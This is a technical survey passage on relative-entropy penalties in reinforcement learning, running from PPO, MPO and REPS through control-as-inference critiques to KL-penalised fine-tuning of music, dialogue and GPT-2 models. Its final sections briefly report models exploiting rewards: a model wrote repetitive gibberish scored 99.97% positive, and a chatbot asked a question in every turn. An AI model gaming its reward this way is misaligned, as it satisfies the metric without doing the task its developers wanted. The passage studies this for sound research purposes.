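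PPO also has a version with a penalty of β KL(π_old || π_new). After each update, it halves β if the relative entropy was less than two thirds of a target value and doubles β if it was more than one and a half times the target. This rule sets the weight of the penalty, roughly as minimizing the dual does in REPS, but by trial and error over successive updates.

Schulman and colleagues compared the versions on seven simulated robot tasks, with three runs of each. They scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. The best clipped version averaged 0.82, the best adaptive penalty 0.74 and the best fixed penalty 0.72. Without clipping or a penalty, the average was −0.39, mainly because of a very bad result on one task. The gap between clipping and the best fixed penalty was thus much smaller than the gap between either of them and using neither.

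*Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) describes PPO as one of the most popular on-policy algorithms. On-policy methods learn only from data the current policy has just collected. PPO is only loosely tied to TRPO's guarantee. Its clipped objective is never higher than the unclipped one, but *Modern Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) points out that many implementations omit the KL term, and the objective is then no longer a lower bound on the return in general.

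### Maximum a posteriori policy optimisation

TRPO and PPO discard their data after each round. Abdolmaleki, Springenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimisation*, wanted an algorithm that could reuse old data, and returned to expectation-maximisation and the REPS formula. The algorithm, MPO, keeps its past experience in a replay buffer. It also trains a second network to estimate Q(s,a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following the current policy π_i. One round proceeds as follows:

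1. Update Q from the replay buffer, with a correction for the fact that older policies collected the data.
2. Draw states from the buffer, draw several actions from π_i in each state, and score every action with Q.
3. Find the temperature η by minimising the dual function g(η) = ηε + η × average over s of log( average over a of exp(Q(s,a)/η) ).
4. Give each action a weight proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/η), scaled so that the weights in each state add up to one.
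5. Train the policy network to make the weighted actions likely, subject to a separate limit on KL(π_i || π_new).

Steps 2 to 4 are the E-step. They produce the Gibbs policy q(a|s) ∝ π_i(a|s) exp(Q(s,a)/η), but only as weights on sampled actions, which is why Abdolmaleki and colleagues call it non-parametric. Step 5 is the M-step, which fits the network's policy to q by minimizing the forward KL divergence. Murphy describes this step as a projection of q back onto the policies the network can represent.

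The dual resembles the one in REPS, but the logarithm is inside the average over states. Each state has its own normaliser, but all states share one η. Suppose two states are equally common and each has two equally likely actions. In one state the actions have values 0 and 2, and in the other 0 and 0.2. At η = 1, the relative entropies are 0.328 and 0.005, for an average of 0.166. With a bound of 0.166, the policy therefore changes mostly where the choice of action makes a large difference.

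MPO takes the distribution of states in the buffer as given, whereas REPS also optimizes how often the agent visits each state. MPO can use Q to compare several actions in the same state without trying them in the environment, which a REPS agent in a continuous space can almost never do. But if Q overestimates an action's value, MPO gives that action too much weight.

The second limit, in the M-step, addresses the loss of exploration that can occur when REPS fits a policy to a few samples. Suppose a Gaussian policy's standard deviation shrinks to a tenth of its old value while its mean stays the same. KL(π_new || π_old) is only 1.8, but KL(π_old || π_new) is 47. Because the limit applies to KL(π_old || π_new), it strongly resists a sudden collapse onto a few actions. Abdolmaleki and colleagues report that it greatly improved stability.

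In 2018, on a simulated obstacle course for a two-legged walker, MPO needed about 70,000 attempts to match a policy that PPO took about a million attempts to learn. The result was a milestone at the time, but it does not measure current methods. MPO also reused old data and PPO did not, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of the Gibbs update. A separate test on three simpler tasks gives better evidence about the update. When the researchers replaced the sampled Gibbs policy with a second network trained under a KL limit, learning was slower but the final performance was only slightly worse.

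Abdolmaleki, Springenberg and colleagues (2018) followed up with *Relative Entropy Regularized Policy Iteration*, which separated the method into evaluating the policy, improving it on samples and fitting a network to the result. This separation let them present the method as an extension of either MPO or a trust-region version of CMA-ES, a search method that learns from scores alone. *V-MPO* (2019) adapted the approach to on-policy data, with a learned value for each state in place of Q. It also gives a reason for having two limits. The E-step limit constrains only the weights on the sampled actions, so the M-step limit is needed to constrain the network, including its behaviour in states that the batch did not contain.

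### Advantage-weighted regression

A simpler method drops both the dual and the second limit. Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, start from a bound on KL(π || μ), where μ is the mixture of past policies that filled the replay buffer. The best policy within the bound is

π*(a|s) = μ(a|s) exp( A(s,a)/β ) / Z(s)

The algorithm first fits a value function V(s) to the returns in the buffer, then trains the policy on the recorded actions, weighting each by exp((R − V(s))/β). It keeps β constant and caps very large weights. The reference policy changes gradually as new attempts replace old ones in the buffer, so it is neither fixed nor simply the last policy.

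Peng and colleagues found that subtracting V(s) was crucial. Subtracting a constant within a state does not change the Gibbs policy, because Z(s) cancels it, but their regression omits Z(s). Suppose every action earns 10 in one state, and two actions earn 1 and 2 in another. With β = 1 and no subtraction, examples from the first state have a weight of 22,026, while the better action in the second has a weight of 7.4. A network with limited capacity would mainly fit the first state, where there is nothing to learn. If the two actions in the second state are equally common, subtracting V(s) changes the weights to 1 in the first state and to 0.61 and 1.65 in the second.

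The method performed competitively on standard control tasks, and it learned better policies from fixed datasets alone than most of its rivals did. However, it can only reweight actions in the data, and in a continuous space each state usually occurs with just one action. *Q-Value Weighted Regression* (2021) adapted it to limited data by using learned Q-values, as MPO does.

### Mirror descent and the choice of reference

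Neu, Gómez and Jonsson (2017), in *A Unified View of Entropy-Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, showed that many of these algorithms are versions of two standard optimisation methods. Mirror descent maximises the objective minus a penalty for distance from the previous solution:

p_{k+1} = the p that maximises [ average reward of p − β D(p || p_k) ]

Dual averaging keeps the same starting point but usually lowers the penalty weight from round to round. REPS is mirror descent with relative entropy between state-action distributions as the distance D. TRPO and dynamic policy programming approximate mirror descent with a distance that compares only the action distributions in each state. Neu and colleagues linked dual averaging to A3C, a popular 2016 algorithm that adds an entropy bonus to the reward. They warned that A3C may never settle on a policy because its objective changes from round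 to round.

Zimin and Neu had made the connection for REPS in 2013 and used it to analyse a harder problem. Their agent knows the transition probabilities, but the rewards can change arbitrarily between attempts. Its regret is the total reward of the best fixed policy, chosen with hindsight, minus the agent's own total. In the simplest case, with one state, n actions, rewards between 0 and 1 and a uniform initial policy, the exponential update satisfies

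regret after T rounds ≤ β log n + T/(8β)

The first term comes from starting with no information about which actions are best, and the second from adjusting the policy to each round's rewards. With the best β, the bound is √(T log n / 2). For ten actions, this is 10.7 after 100 rounds and 107 after 10,000, so the bound on average regret per round falls from 0.107 to 0.011. Zimin and Neu proved a near-optimal bound for problems with many states, and Dick and colleagues independently proved a similar result in 2014. Neu and colleagues conclude that REPS converges to the best policy when rewards stay the same.

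They also claim that an exact version of TRPO converges to the best policy, which is stronger than the original guarantee that the return never falls. Their update, π_new ∝ π_old exp(A/β), comes from putting the new policy first in the relative entropy. The 2015 algorithm puts the old policy first, so their proof applies to a close variant of TRPO.

The table extends the repeated updates in the three-answer example to five rounds, with β = 1 throughout. It shows how much the probability of the best answer, C, depends on whether the reference moves.

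| Reference | Start | 1 update | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous policy | 0.050 | 0.211 | 0.517 | 0.779 | 0.912 | 0.967 |
| Fixed anchor | 0.050 | 0.211 | 0.211 | 0.211 | 0.211 | 0.211 |

Dual averaging keeps the reference fixed, but with a penalty weight of 1/k in round k, it gives the same probabilities here as the moving reference. A fixed reference therefore prevents convergence to the best answer only if the penalty weight also stays fixed.

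Neu and colleagues found the same pattern in a grid world where the agent had to learn the effects of its moves from experience. The rewards were 5, 50 and 200, and the largest was the hardest to reach. Every algorithm performed poorly with a strong penalty and settled too early for the intermediate reward with a very weak one. At moderate settings, the methods with a moving reference or a falling penalty sometimes found the path to 200. The method with a fixed uniform reference and a fixed penalty never found the best policy in any of 20 runs per setting. Neu and colleagues call that combination a bad choice, which is right if the aim is only to maximise reward. If departing from the reference is undesirable in itself, 0.211 is the correct answer and 0.967 is too high.

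*Entropic Regularization of Markov Decision Processes* (2019) extends the mirror-descent account from relative entropy to the wider family of f-divergences, most of which do not lead to an exponential update.

### Sampling bias and guarantees for REPS

The convergence results for REPS assume that the agent can solve each round's problem exactly. In practice, it minimises a dual estimated from samples, which gives lucky transitions too much weight. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a state worth 0 or a state worth 2, and η = 1. The action's average value is 1, so its weight should be e, or 2.72. If the agent computes the weight from one observed outcome, the weight averages (1 + 7.39)/2 = 4.19, which is 54 percent too high. If it averages two outcomes before taking the exponential, the excess falls to 27 percent, and with ten outcomes it is 5 percent.

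Pacchiano, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Near Optimal Policy Optimization via REPS*, observed that a decade after its introduction, REPS still had no performance guarantees for gradient-based or stochastic solvers. They proved that, with exact gradients, a nearly optimal solution of the REPS objective gives a nearly optimal policy. For gradients estimated from samples, they gave a method that still converges to the best regularised policy but requires generative access, which is the ability to sample the outcome of any action in any state as often as needed. A robot can be trained this way in a simulator but not in the real world.

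### Relative entropy pathwise policy optimisation

*Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (Voelcker, Brunnbauer and colleagues, 2025) keeps the REPS idea of bounding the update but drops the exponential weights. It trains a Q-network on fresh data, computes how the network's estimate would change if the action changed slightly, and adjusts the policy in the direction that raises the estimate. This pathwise gradient varies less between batches than the gradients in TRPO and PPO, which rely on the scores of sampled actions, but it works only if the Q-network is accurate.

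Since Q is reliable only near the recent data, the REPPO algorithm limits KL(π_old || π_new). When a sampled estimate of this divergence exceeds the limit, the training loss for that state leaves out reward and only reduces the divergence. REPPO also sets a minimum for the policy's entropy and adjusts the weights on both constraints during training. Without the entropy minimum, the KL limit could almost stop learning if entropy collapsed. Moving the mean of a Gaussian policy by d produces a relative entropy of d²/(2σ²), so if the standard deviation σ shrinks to a tenth, the mean can move only a tenth as far within the same limit.

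Voelcker and colleagues tested REPPO on 31 simulated movement and manipulation tasks, using the same settings for all of them. In a running-time comparison, REPPO and PPO both converged on most tasks in 600 to 800 seconds, and REPPO's normalised returns were about 33 percent higher. By the end of training, about four in five REPPO runs had reached a high score and never fallen below it, roughly 40 percentage points more than with PPO. The KL limit alone does not explain this. When the researchers replaced only REPPO's policy objective with PPO's clipped one, it did slightly worse than ordinary PPO.

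## Reinforcement learning as a graphical model, and the objections, 2009–2026

Trust-region methods change their reference policy after every update. Another family of deep reinforcement-learning algorithms keeps a fixed, uniform reference, so the relative-entropy penalty amounts to a reward for entropy. Researchers usually derive these algorithms from a graphical model, a diagram of random variables and their dependencies. Most later papers use the version in Levine's 2018 tutorial, *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*. Critics have objected that the inference treats lucky outcomes as if the agent could rely on them, ignores the agent's uncertainty about its environment, and conditions on an event that nobody observes.

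### The model and its messages

At each time step, the model contains a state, an action and an optimality variable O. The state and action set the probability of the next state, as usual, and also the probability that O is "yes":

P(O = yes | s, a) = exp( r(s,a) )

As in the one-step case, subtracting the highest reward from every reward keeps these probabilities at or below one. The posterior probability of a run, given a "yes" at every step, is proportional to its prior probability times the exponential of its total reward.

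To extract a policy, one works backwards from the last step. Let m(s,a) be the probability that every remaining step is "yes" if the agent takes action a in state s and draws its later actions from a prior π0. Let m(s) be the same probability before the agent has chosen a. These backward messages satisfy

m(s,a) = exp( r(s,a) ) Σ P(s'|s,a) m(s')

m(s) = Σ π0(a|s) m(s,a)

with m equal to 1 after the last step. Bayes' rule then gives the policy:

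π(a|s) = π0(a|s) m(s,a) / m(s)

Levine takes the prior to be uniform and leaves it out as a constant. Writing Q(s,a) for log m(s,a) and V(s) for log m(s), this gives

V(s) = log Σ exp( Q(s,a) )

π(a|s) = exp( Q(s,a) − V(s) )

The soft value V and the policy have the same form as under maximum causal entropy, and V is close to the largest Q when one action is much better than the rest. If action a in state s always leads to the same next state s', Q(s,a) is r(s,a) + V(s'), as in ordinary planning. Assuming a uniform prior loses no generality, because adding log π0(a|s) to the reward has the same effect as using π0 as the prior. The model therefore also covers a penalty for departing from a pretrained language model.

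Suppose a run has two steps with certain outcomes, and the first step earns nothing. Going left leads to a state with two actions that earn 0 and −1, while going right leads to a state where both actions earn −0.5. With a uniform prior, the messages are (1 + 0.368)/2 = 0.684 for the left state and 0.607 for the right one, so the policy goes left with probability 0.53. Choosing at random in the second step would earn −0.5 on average in either state, but left is more likely because it leads to the action that earns 0, which the agent then takes with probability 0.73.

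### Soft Q-learning and soft actor-critic

Soft Q-learning estimates Q from experience. Haarnoja and colleagues developed a version for neural networks in 2017. When action a leads from s to s' with reward r, the algorithm moves its estimate of Q(s,a) towards r + γV(s'), where γ is the discount factor. V(s) is β log Σₐ exp(Q(s,a)/β), where β is the temperature, and the algorithm chooses action a with probability exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/β). As β approaches zero, it becomes ordinary Q-learning.

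With continuous actions, the sum in V becomes an integral that is hard to compute. Soft actor-critic (Haarnoja and colleagues, 2018) avoids the integral by training a second network, the actor, to represent the policy and maximise the average of Q(s,a) − β log π(a|s). By the shortfall identity, this fits the actor to the Gibbs policy by reverse KL. Maximum a posteriori policy optimisation uses forward KL instead. In 2020, *Reinforcement Learning as Iterative and Amortised Inference*, by Millidge, Seth and colleagues, called soft actor-critic the then state of the art among algorithms that learn without a model of the environment.

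### Counting on luck

When outcomes are random, the exact messages give

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + log Σ P(s'|s,a) exp( V(s') )

Like the path weights described earlier, this rule favours risky actions. Suppose an agent can choose between a sure reward of 1 and a gamble that gives 5 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. The weight of the sure reward is e, or 2.72. The weight of the gamble is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 148.4 = 15.74. With equal priors, the exact posterior probability of the gamble is 15.74/18.46, or about 0.85, although the gamble's mean reward is only 0.5.

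This happens because conditioning on "yes" changes the probabilities of chance outcomes as well as those of actions. If the agent gambled and the result was "yes", it probably won, and the posterior probability of winning is 0.94 instead of 0.1. Levine describes this as assuming that the agent can alter the dynamics, subject to a relative-entropy penalty. In the example, raising the probability of winning from 0.1 to 0.94 incurs a penalty of 1.96 and raises the expected reward to 4.71, for a net value of 2.76, the logarithm of 15.74. Todorov's controller can change the dynamics in this way, but a gambler cannot change the chance of winning. An agent that follows the exact posterior earns an average of 0.57 per round, while one that always takes the sure reward earns 1.

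Levine's remedy is to hold the dynamics fixed. Among all distributions over runs in which chance follows its true probabilities, he looks for the one with the smallest reverse KL to the posterior. This is a form of variational inference, which approximates a distribution by the best member of a restricted family. With the uniform prior left out, Jensen's inequality gives

log P(all yes) ≥ average of Σ ( r(s,a) − log π(a|s) )

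and maximising the right-hand side leads to the maximum causal entropy policy, which averages V(s') over chance outcomes without the exponential.

The gamble's weight is now exp(0.5), or 1.65, so the agent chooses it with probability 1.65/4.37, or about 0.38, and earns 0.81 per round on average. The agent still gambles only because the objective rewards entropy. At a temperature of 0.1, the fixed-dynamics policy gambles less than 1 percent of the time, while the exact posterior gambles almost always. Soft Q-learning follows the fixed-dynamics rule because its updates average V(s') over the outcomes that occur.

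Restricting the variational form to fixed dynamics simplifies the calculation and also gives better decisions. In the example, the relative entropy from the fixed-dynamics solution to the exact posterior is 1.44, so the solution is a poor approximation. But a closer one would have to use the wrong odds of winning. The decisions are better because the variational form does not match that part of the posterior, and the reason for leaving it unmatched comes from outside the model.

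If each action has only one possible outcome, the logarithm and exponential cancel and the two rules agree. The objection about luck therefore does not apply to a language model that only appends tokens to its own text, but it does apply when a tool or a user responds at random. Suppose a model can either answer from memory for a reward of 1 or call an unreliable tool that leads to a reward of 5 one time in ten and otherwise to 0. The reference model does each half the time. If developers weight complete transcripts by exp(reward) and train the model to imitate its own tokens in them, the trained model will call the tool with probability 0.85. If they instead maximise average reward minus the relative entropy of the model's own choices, the probability is 0.38.

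### Ignoring what the agent does not know

The gamble's odds are known, so the agent learns nothing by playing it again. In reinforcement learning, the agent is usually also uncertain about fixed facts that it could discover, such as the reward for an untried action. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, 2020) argues that the model leaves out this second kind, called epistemic uncertainty, and that algorithms based on the model therefore explore badly.

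Their simplest example has N actions and a single state. Action 1 gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives either 2 every time or −2 every time, with equal probability. Each of the other actions gives 0.999. If there are more than a few rounds, the agent should try action 2 in the first one. If the reward is −2, the agent gets 3 less than action 1 would have given and never repeats action 2. If the reward is 2, the agent gets 1 more than action 1 would give in every later round.

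A soft policy uses only the mean reward of action 2, which is zero. With ten actions and a temperature of 1, it chooses action 2 about 4 percent of the time and the eight distractors about 85 percent of the time, although action 2 has a 0.5 probability of being the best action and none of the distractors can be. With 100 actions, the chance of trying action 2 falls to about 1 in 270, and lowering the temperature to 0.1 reduces it to about 1 in 2 million.

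O'Donoghue and colleagues measured regret, the reward lost compared with an agent that knows the environment, averaged over the two possible environments. The best possible method has a regret of 1.5. Thompson sampling (1933), which draws one environment at random from the agent's current beliefs and acts optimally for it, has a regret of 2. The regret of soft Q-learning grows in proportion to N even at the best temperature, and typically much faster at others.

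They also used DeepSea, an N-by-N grid. The agent starts at the top left and drops one row at each step, moving left or right. Each move to the right carries a small penalty, and the only positive reward is in the bottom right corner, so the agent must go right every time to reach it. An agent that chooses at random in a grid of size 20 succeeds about once in a million episodes. In the 2020 tests, soft Q-learning's learning time grew too fast for large grids, while Thompson sampling and K-learning could still solve them. The result was the same with lookup tables and with small neural networks.

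K-learning, which O'Donoghue introduced in 2018, slightly changes soft Q-learning. It averages exp(Q/β) over the agent's beliefs about Q, whereas soft Q-learning averages the rewards first and then takes the exponential. At a temperature of 1, this gives action 2 a weight of (e² + e⁻²)/2 = 3.76, compared with 2.72 for action 1. Lowering the temperature now makes action 2 more likely, and at 0.1 the agent tries it almost at once. For larger problems, K-learning adds a bonus of about σ²/(2βn) to each action's estimated reward, where n is the number of times the agent has tried that action and σ is a constant.

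The same exponential average that makes an agent reckless with known gambles therefore also makes it explore actions whose values it doesn't know. An agent that tries action 2 and receives −2 knows the action's value from then on, so its optimism leads to only one bad round. But losing a known gamble doesn't change the odds or the exponential weight, so the agent bets again.

O'Donoghue and colleagues accept that algorithms from the standard model are easy to implement with neural networks and can perform extremely well where exploration is not the main difficulty. They object partly to the use of the terms "optimality" and "posterior inference" in papers, because these terms suggest that the policy reflects the probability that each action is best, which it does not in the example.

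### Inferring which actions are optimal

Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue (2023), in *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right*, replaced the stipulated likelihood with the agent's beliefs. For each state and action, they considered the probability that the optimal policy reaches that state and takes that action.

A chain of L states illustrates the importance of reaching the last state. At each state, the agent can move right for a tiny negative reward or leave for zero reward. The last state gives a reward of +1 in one possible environment and −1 in the other, and the two are equally likely. Soft Q-learning moves right with probability 0.5 at each state, so it needs on the order of 2^L episodes to reach the end, or hundreds of thousands for a chain of 20. Inferring separately at each state whether moving right is optimal gives the same probabilities and is just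 as slow. But if the first move right was optimal, the last state must give +1, so the agent should keep moving right. An agent that conditions on its earlier moves having been optimal reaches the end after two episodes on average.

Thompson sampling achieves the same by keeping one sampled environment for a whole episode, and Tarbouriech and colleagues prove that its average behaviour matches the posterior probabilities exactly. Computing them directly is usually intractable. Their approximation, VAPOR, chooses the visit probabilities λ(s,a) of a policy to maximise

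Σ λ(s,a) [ r̄(s,a) + σ(s,a) √( −2 log λ(s,a) ) ]

where r̄ is the expected reward and σ measures the agent's uncertainty about it. An action with a visit probability of 0.1 gets a bonus of 2.15σ, and σ shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of visits. In effect, each state and action has its own temperature, which falls towards zero as the agent learns. Under the standard model with a fixed temperature of 1, an agent choosing between known rewards of 0 and 1 takes the worse action 27 percent of the time forever.

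In the chain, VAPOR reaches the end in the first episode. Tarbouriech and colleagues prove that with S states, A actions and known transition probabilities, VAPOR's expected regret after T steps grows no faster than √(SAT), apart from logarithmic factors, so quadrupling the number of steps roughly halves the bound on average regret per step. The proof assumes that the agent's prior is correct and that rewards are independent across state-action pairs. If the agent must also learn the transition probabilities, the bound is multiplied by the episode length.

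VAPOR solved large DeepSea grids sooner than Thompson sampling and K-learning, averaged over ten runs. For neural networks, the researchers simplified it to VAPOR-lite, which rewards only the policy's entropy, weighted by uncertainty. On 57 Atari games in 2023, VAPOR-lite matched the peak score of an otherwise identical agent without an entropy reward in about half as many frames, and that of an agent with a fixed entropy reward in about two thirds as many. These gains are useful but far smaller than the exponential gap in DeepSea, which was built to make exploration hard.

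### Active inference

Active inference, a theory from neuroscience, also derives action from probabilistic inference, but it treats reward as a fixed prior over the outcomes the agent wants instead of as the likelihood of an observed "yes". Its objective also includes the information an action is expected to yield, which the standard control model lacks. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (Kandemir and Çelikok, 2026) shows that this addition alone does not fix exploration. Information gain about an action's effects falls as 1/n after n trials, while the error in the action's estimated value falls as 1/√n. After 100 trials, the information gain is down to about a hundredth while the error is still about a tenth, so an agent that always takes the highest-scoring action can abandon the best one for good. With any fixed weight on information, regret can keep growing in proportion to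 the number of episodes. Taking the square root of the information gain and scaling it by the range of possible values reduces this growth to the order of the square root of the number of episodes. If the reward function stays the same, this guarantee is no better than that of methods that track uncertainty about value directly. The calibrated information gain has an advantage over those methods when an adversary sets new rewards in response to the agent's data. These theorems cover small, discrete environments, so they leave open how active inference performs with large neural networks.

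### An event that nobody observes

VAPOR infers something that is true or false of the environment, but the optimality variable in the standard model has no such independent meaning, and its likelihood is stipulated. *Optimistic Reinforcement Learning by Forward Kullback-Leibler Divergence Optimization* (2021) acknowledges that any increasing function with values between 0 and 1 would work, and adopts the exponential because earlier work used it. Millidge and colleagues show that two well-known planning algorithms differ only in this choice. The cross-entropy method sets the probability of "yes" to 1 for runs that score above a threshold and 0 for the rest, while a path-integral planner uses the exponential.

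The choice has large effects. In the three-answer example, where the rewards are 0, 1 and 2, three increasing likelihoods give three quite different posteriors:

| Probability of "yes" | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to exp(reward) | 0.400 | 0.389 | 0.211 |
| Proportional to reward | 0 | 0.714 | 0.286 |
| 1 if the reward is above 0.5, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0.833 | 0.167 |

Bayes' rule is equally satisfied in every row, so it cannot be the reason for preferring the exponential.

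Levine's tutorial gives the defenders' reply that the optimality variable is a notational convenience. One can delete it and attach the factor exp(r(s,a)) directly to each state-action pair, as Ziebart did in 2010, without changing the messages, the soft values or the policy. O'Donoghue and colleagues accept a similar reading, in which the "probabilities" are dummy variables that help describe an algorithm. The model also remains useful for designing algorithms, since its variational form can accommodate a restricted policy network or an agent that sees only part of the state.

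The reply that the optimality variable is only notation answers the objection that the method depends on evidence nobody has. But if the variable is only notation, conditioning on it gives no reason to adopt the resulting policy, and the exponential has to be justified by the penalised objective. The Bayesian account of fine-tuning stipulates the same likelihood.

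## The penalty reaches language models, 2016–2022

When the reference is a network trained on examples, a relative-entropy penalty not only rewards random choice but also helps preserve what the network learned. From 2016, researchers used rewards to correct particular faults in networks that generate music, dialogue and prose. These rewards left out much of what makes a sequence good, so the researchers kept a fixed copy of the original network and penalised departures from it.

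### Melodies with rules

Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, began with a small network that had learned to predict the next note in 30,000 songs. Its own melodies wandered, and 63 percent of its notes belonged to excessively repeated runs. The researchers took a set of rules from a textbook on composition, such as staying in key, resolving large leaps and repeating short motifs, and turned them into a reward. They knew that the rules did not fully describe a good melody, so they maximised

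E[r]/c − KL(π || π0)

where π0 is the original network and both terms cover a whole melody. Multiplying by c gives the penalised objective J, with c as the penalty weight β. The network chooses every note itself, so the problem meets the main condition of Todorov's control theory, and the paper presents the method as KL control.

Jaques and colleagues compared three ways of learning the value of each note a in a melody s. After the note, the melody becomes s', and each method moves its estimate towards a different target:

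Q-learning: log π0(a|s) + r/c + γ max Q(s',a')

Ψ-learning: log π0(a|s) + r/c + γ log Σ exp( Ψ(s',a') )

G-learning: r/c + γ log Σ π0(a'|s') exp( G(s',a') )

The Q-learning version rewards notes to which the original network gives high probability, but it has no entropy term, so its best policy always plays the same note in the same situation. After training, the researchers sampled from a softmax of the Q-values. The Ψ-learning version is Rawlik's method with a fixed reference instead of a moving one. G-learning estimates only a correction G and plays notes with probability proportional to π0 exp(G). Since Ψ equals log π0 + G, Ψ-learning and G-learning would give the same policy if the calculations were exact.

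With c = 0.5, the networks produced these results over 100,000 melodies each:

| Measure | Original | Q | Ψ | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes in excessive repeats | 63.3% | 0.0% | 0.02% | 0.03% |
| Notes out of key | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.6% | 28.7% |
| Large leaps resolved | 77.2% | 91.1% | 90.0% | 52.2% |
| Melodies that start on the tonic | 0.9% | 28.8% | 28.7% | 0.0% |
| Notes in a motif | 5.9% | 75.7% | 73.8% | 69.3% |
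| Melodies with a single highest note | 64.7% | 56.4% | 59.4% | 37.1% |

The reward sizes explain part of the pattern. Repeating a note excessively lost 100 points, while having a single highest note earned only 3. G-learning did much worse than Ψ-learning on several rules. Their exact solutions are the same, so this difference must come from the approximations in training.

Jaques and colleagues also trained a network on the rules alone. The original network gave this network's notes an average log-probability of −3.65, about the same as for notes picked at random from the 38 possible actions. The notes of all three penalised networks scored higher. In 192 comparisons, listeners preferred the melodies of each penalised network to those of the original, and they liked the Q and Ψ melodies about equally. The listeners did not hear the network trained on rules alone, so their ratings are better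 evidence of the reward's value than of the penalty's.

A second experiment, on generating drug-like molecules as strings of characters, showed that a penalty for departing from the original network gives little protection against shortcuts that network already makes likely. The share of valid molecules rose from 30.3 to 35.8 percent, but a score for drug-likeness fell from 0.678 to 0.417. The tuned network tended to generate simple molecules with many carbon atoms, which satisfied much of the reward and were already likely under the original network.

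### Learning from recorded conversations

In dialogue, the penalty also helped with limited data. In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) wanted to improve a chatbot using a fixed batch of 14,232 exchanges, with no new conversations during training. They computed rewards from signs that users enjoyed talking to it, such as positive sentiment, laughter and long conversations, and also rewarded the chatbot for asking questions.

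Ordinary Q-learning does badly in this setting because it takes the maximum over many uncertain estimates. The chatbot had a vocabulary of 20,000 words. If every word had a true value of zero and the estimates had independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate would be about 4. A program that can experiment would try the overrated word and correct its estimate, but one that learns from a fixed batch cannot. The penalty favors words to which the pretrained model assigns a high probability, because the batch is more likely to contain evidence about them.

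Ninety crowd workers chatted with the trained models and rated them from 1 to 7 on quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy. The total score averaged 11.9 for Q-learning without the penalty, 14.0 for Q-learning with it, and 14.7 for Ψ-learning with it. The unpenalised model had learned to ask a question in every turn and to use the maximum of 30 tokens, often without making sense. The penalised models drew more positive reactions from users than the pretrained model did, but their quality ratings were no better.

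### Human comparisons as the reward

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, replaced hand-written rewards with a reward model. Their language model, a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, continued passages from books in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style and summarised news articles and Reddit posts. Labellers picked the best of four outputs, and the researchers fitted the reward model to these choices with Luce's rule, taking the exponential of the reward as each output's strength. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the probabilities under this rule, so they normalised the reward to have mean 0 and variance 1 on the original model's outputs. This also makes β easier to compare between runs.

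They then subtracted the penalty from the reward itself:

R(x,y) = r(x,y) − β log( π(y|x) / π0(y|x) )

Here x is the prompt and y the answer. The penalised objective J is the average of R over the model's answers. Ziegler and colleagues gave three reasons for the penalty. It encourages varied answers, and it keeps the model close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. In the style tasks, it also keeps the text coherent and on topic, since they had asked labellers to judge only style.

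The logarithm for a whole answer is the sum of the logarithms for its tokens, so training can apply the penalty token by token and add the reward model's score at the last one. Suppose the original model gives the three tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, and the tuned model gives them 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. With β = 0.1, the penalties are 0.018, 0.041 and 0.069. If the answer scores 1, its three tokens receive rewards of −0.018, −0.041 and 0.931. A token receives a small bonus if the tuned model gives it a lower probability than the original model does, although the average penalty is never negative. *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization* (2023) explains that implementations use only the tokens the model wrote because computing the relative entropy over the entire vocabulary at every step takes too much memory.

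Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) does the training inside this loop:

1. The current model answers a batch of prompts, 1,024 at a time in the style tasks.
2. The reward model scores the answers, and the program subtracts the penalty for each token.
3. PPO makes four passes over the batch, with its usual clipping relative to the model that wrote the answers.
4. In runs with a target for the relative entropy, a controller adjusts β.
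5. The updated model answers a new batch.

The controller is a short formula:

e = ( KL − target ) / target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

β_new = β ( 1 + 0.1 e )

Each adjustment changes β by at most 2 percent, so doubling it takes at least 35 adjustments. The target relative entropy was 10 nats (units based on natural logarithms) for cheerful text and 6 for descriptive text. Over 24 tokens, 10 nats means that the tuned model makes each token it writes about 1.5 times as likely, on a geometric average, as the original model does.

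### How close PPO came to the Gibbs policy

Ziegler and colleagues introduced the controller because runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended with quite different relative entropies. Each β has only one Gibbs policy, so these runs cannot all have reached it.

They also measured the shortfall directly, using a sentiment classifier as a known reward. They estimated the highest reward possible at a given relative entropy by drawing many continuations from the original model and weighting each by exp(r/β). After two million training continuations, the PPO policies earned clearly less reward than the Gibbs policy with the same relative entropy, though longer training closed most of the gap. The comparison covered only small departures from the original model, because larger ones would have required too many samples.

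Later work also suggests that standard training does not reach the highest reward possible at a given relative entropy. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) describes a method that spreads the final score over the tokens of an answer. It achieved a higher reward than the standard method at almost every value of the relative entropy. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) changed only the algorithm, which made less difference. It learned the value of each token, as Jaques had done, and its final rewards on summaries and dialogue were similar to PPO's.

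### Training without the penalty

When Ziegler and colleagues removed the penalty in the sentiment test, the model wrote gibberish, with nearly the same string of repeated words after every prompt. The classifier rated this text 99.97 percent likely to be positive. Replacing the penalty with an entropy bonus made the gibberish more varied but left the average score the same. Making the output more random was therefore not enough to keep it readable, and the model had to stay close to a model of real text.

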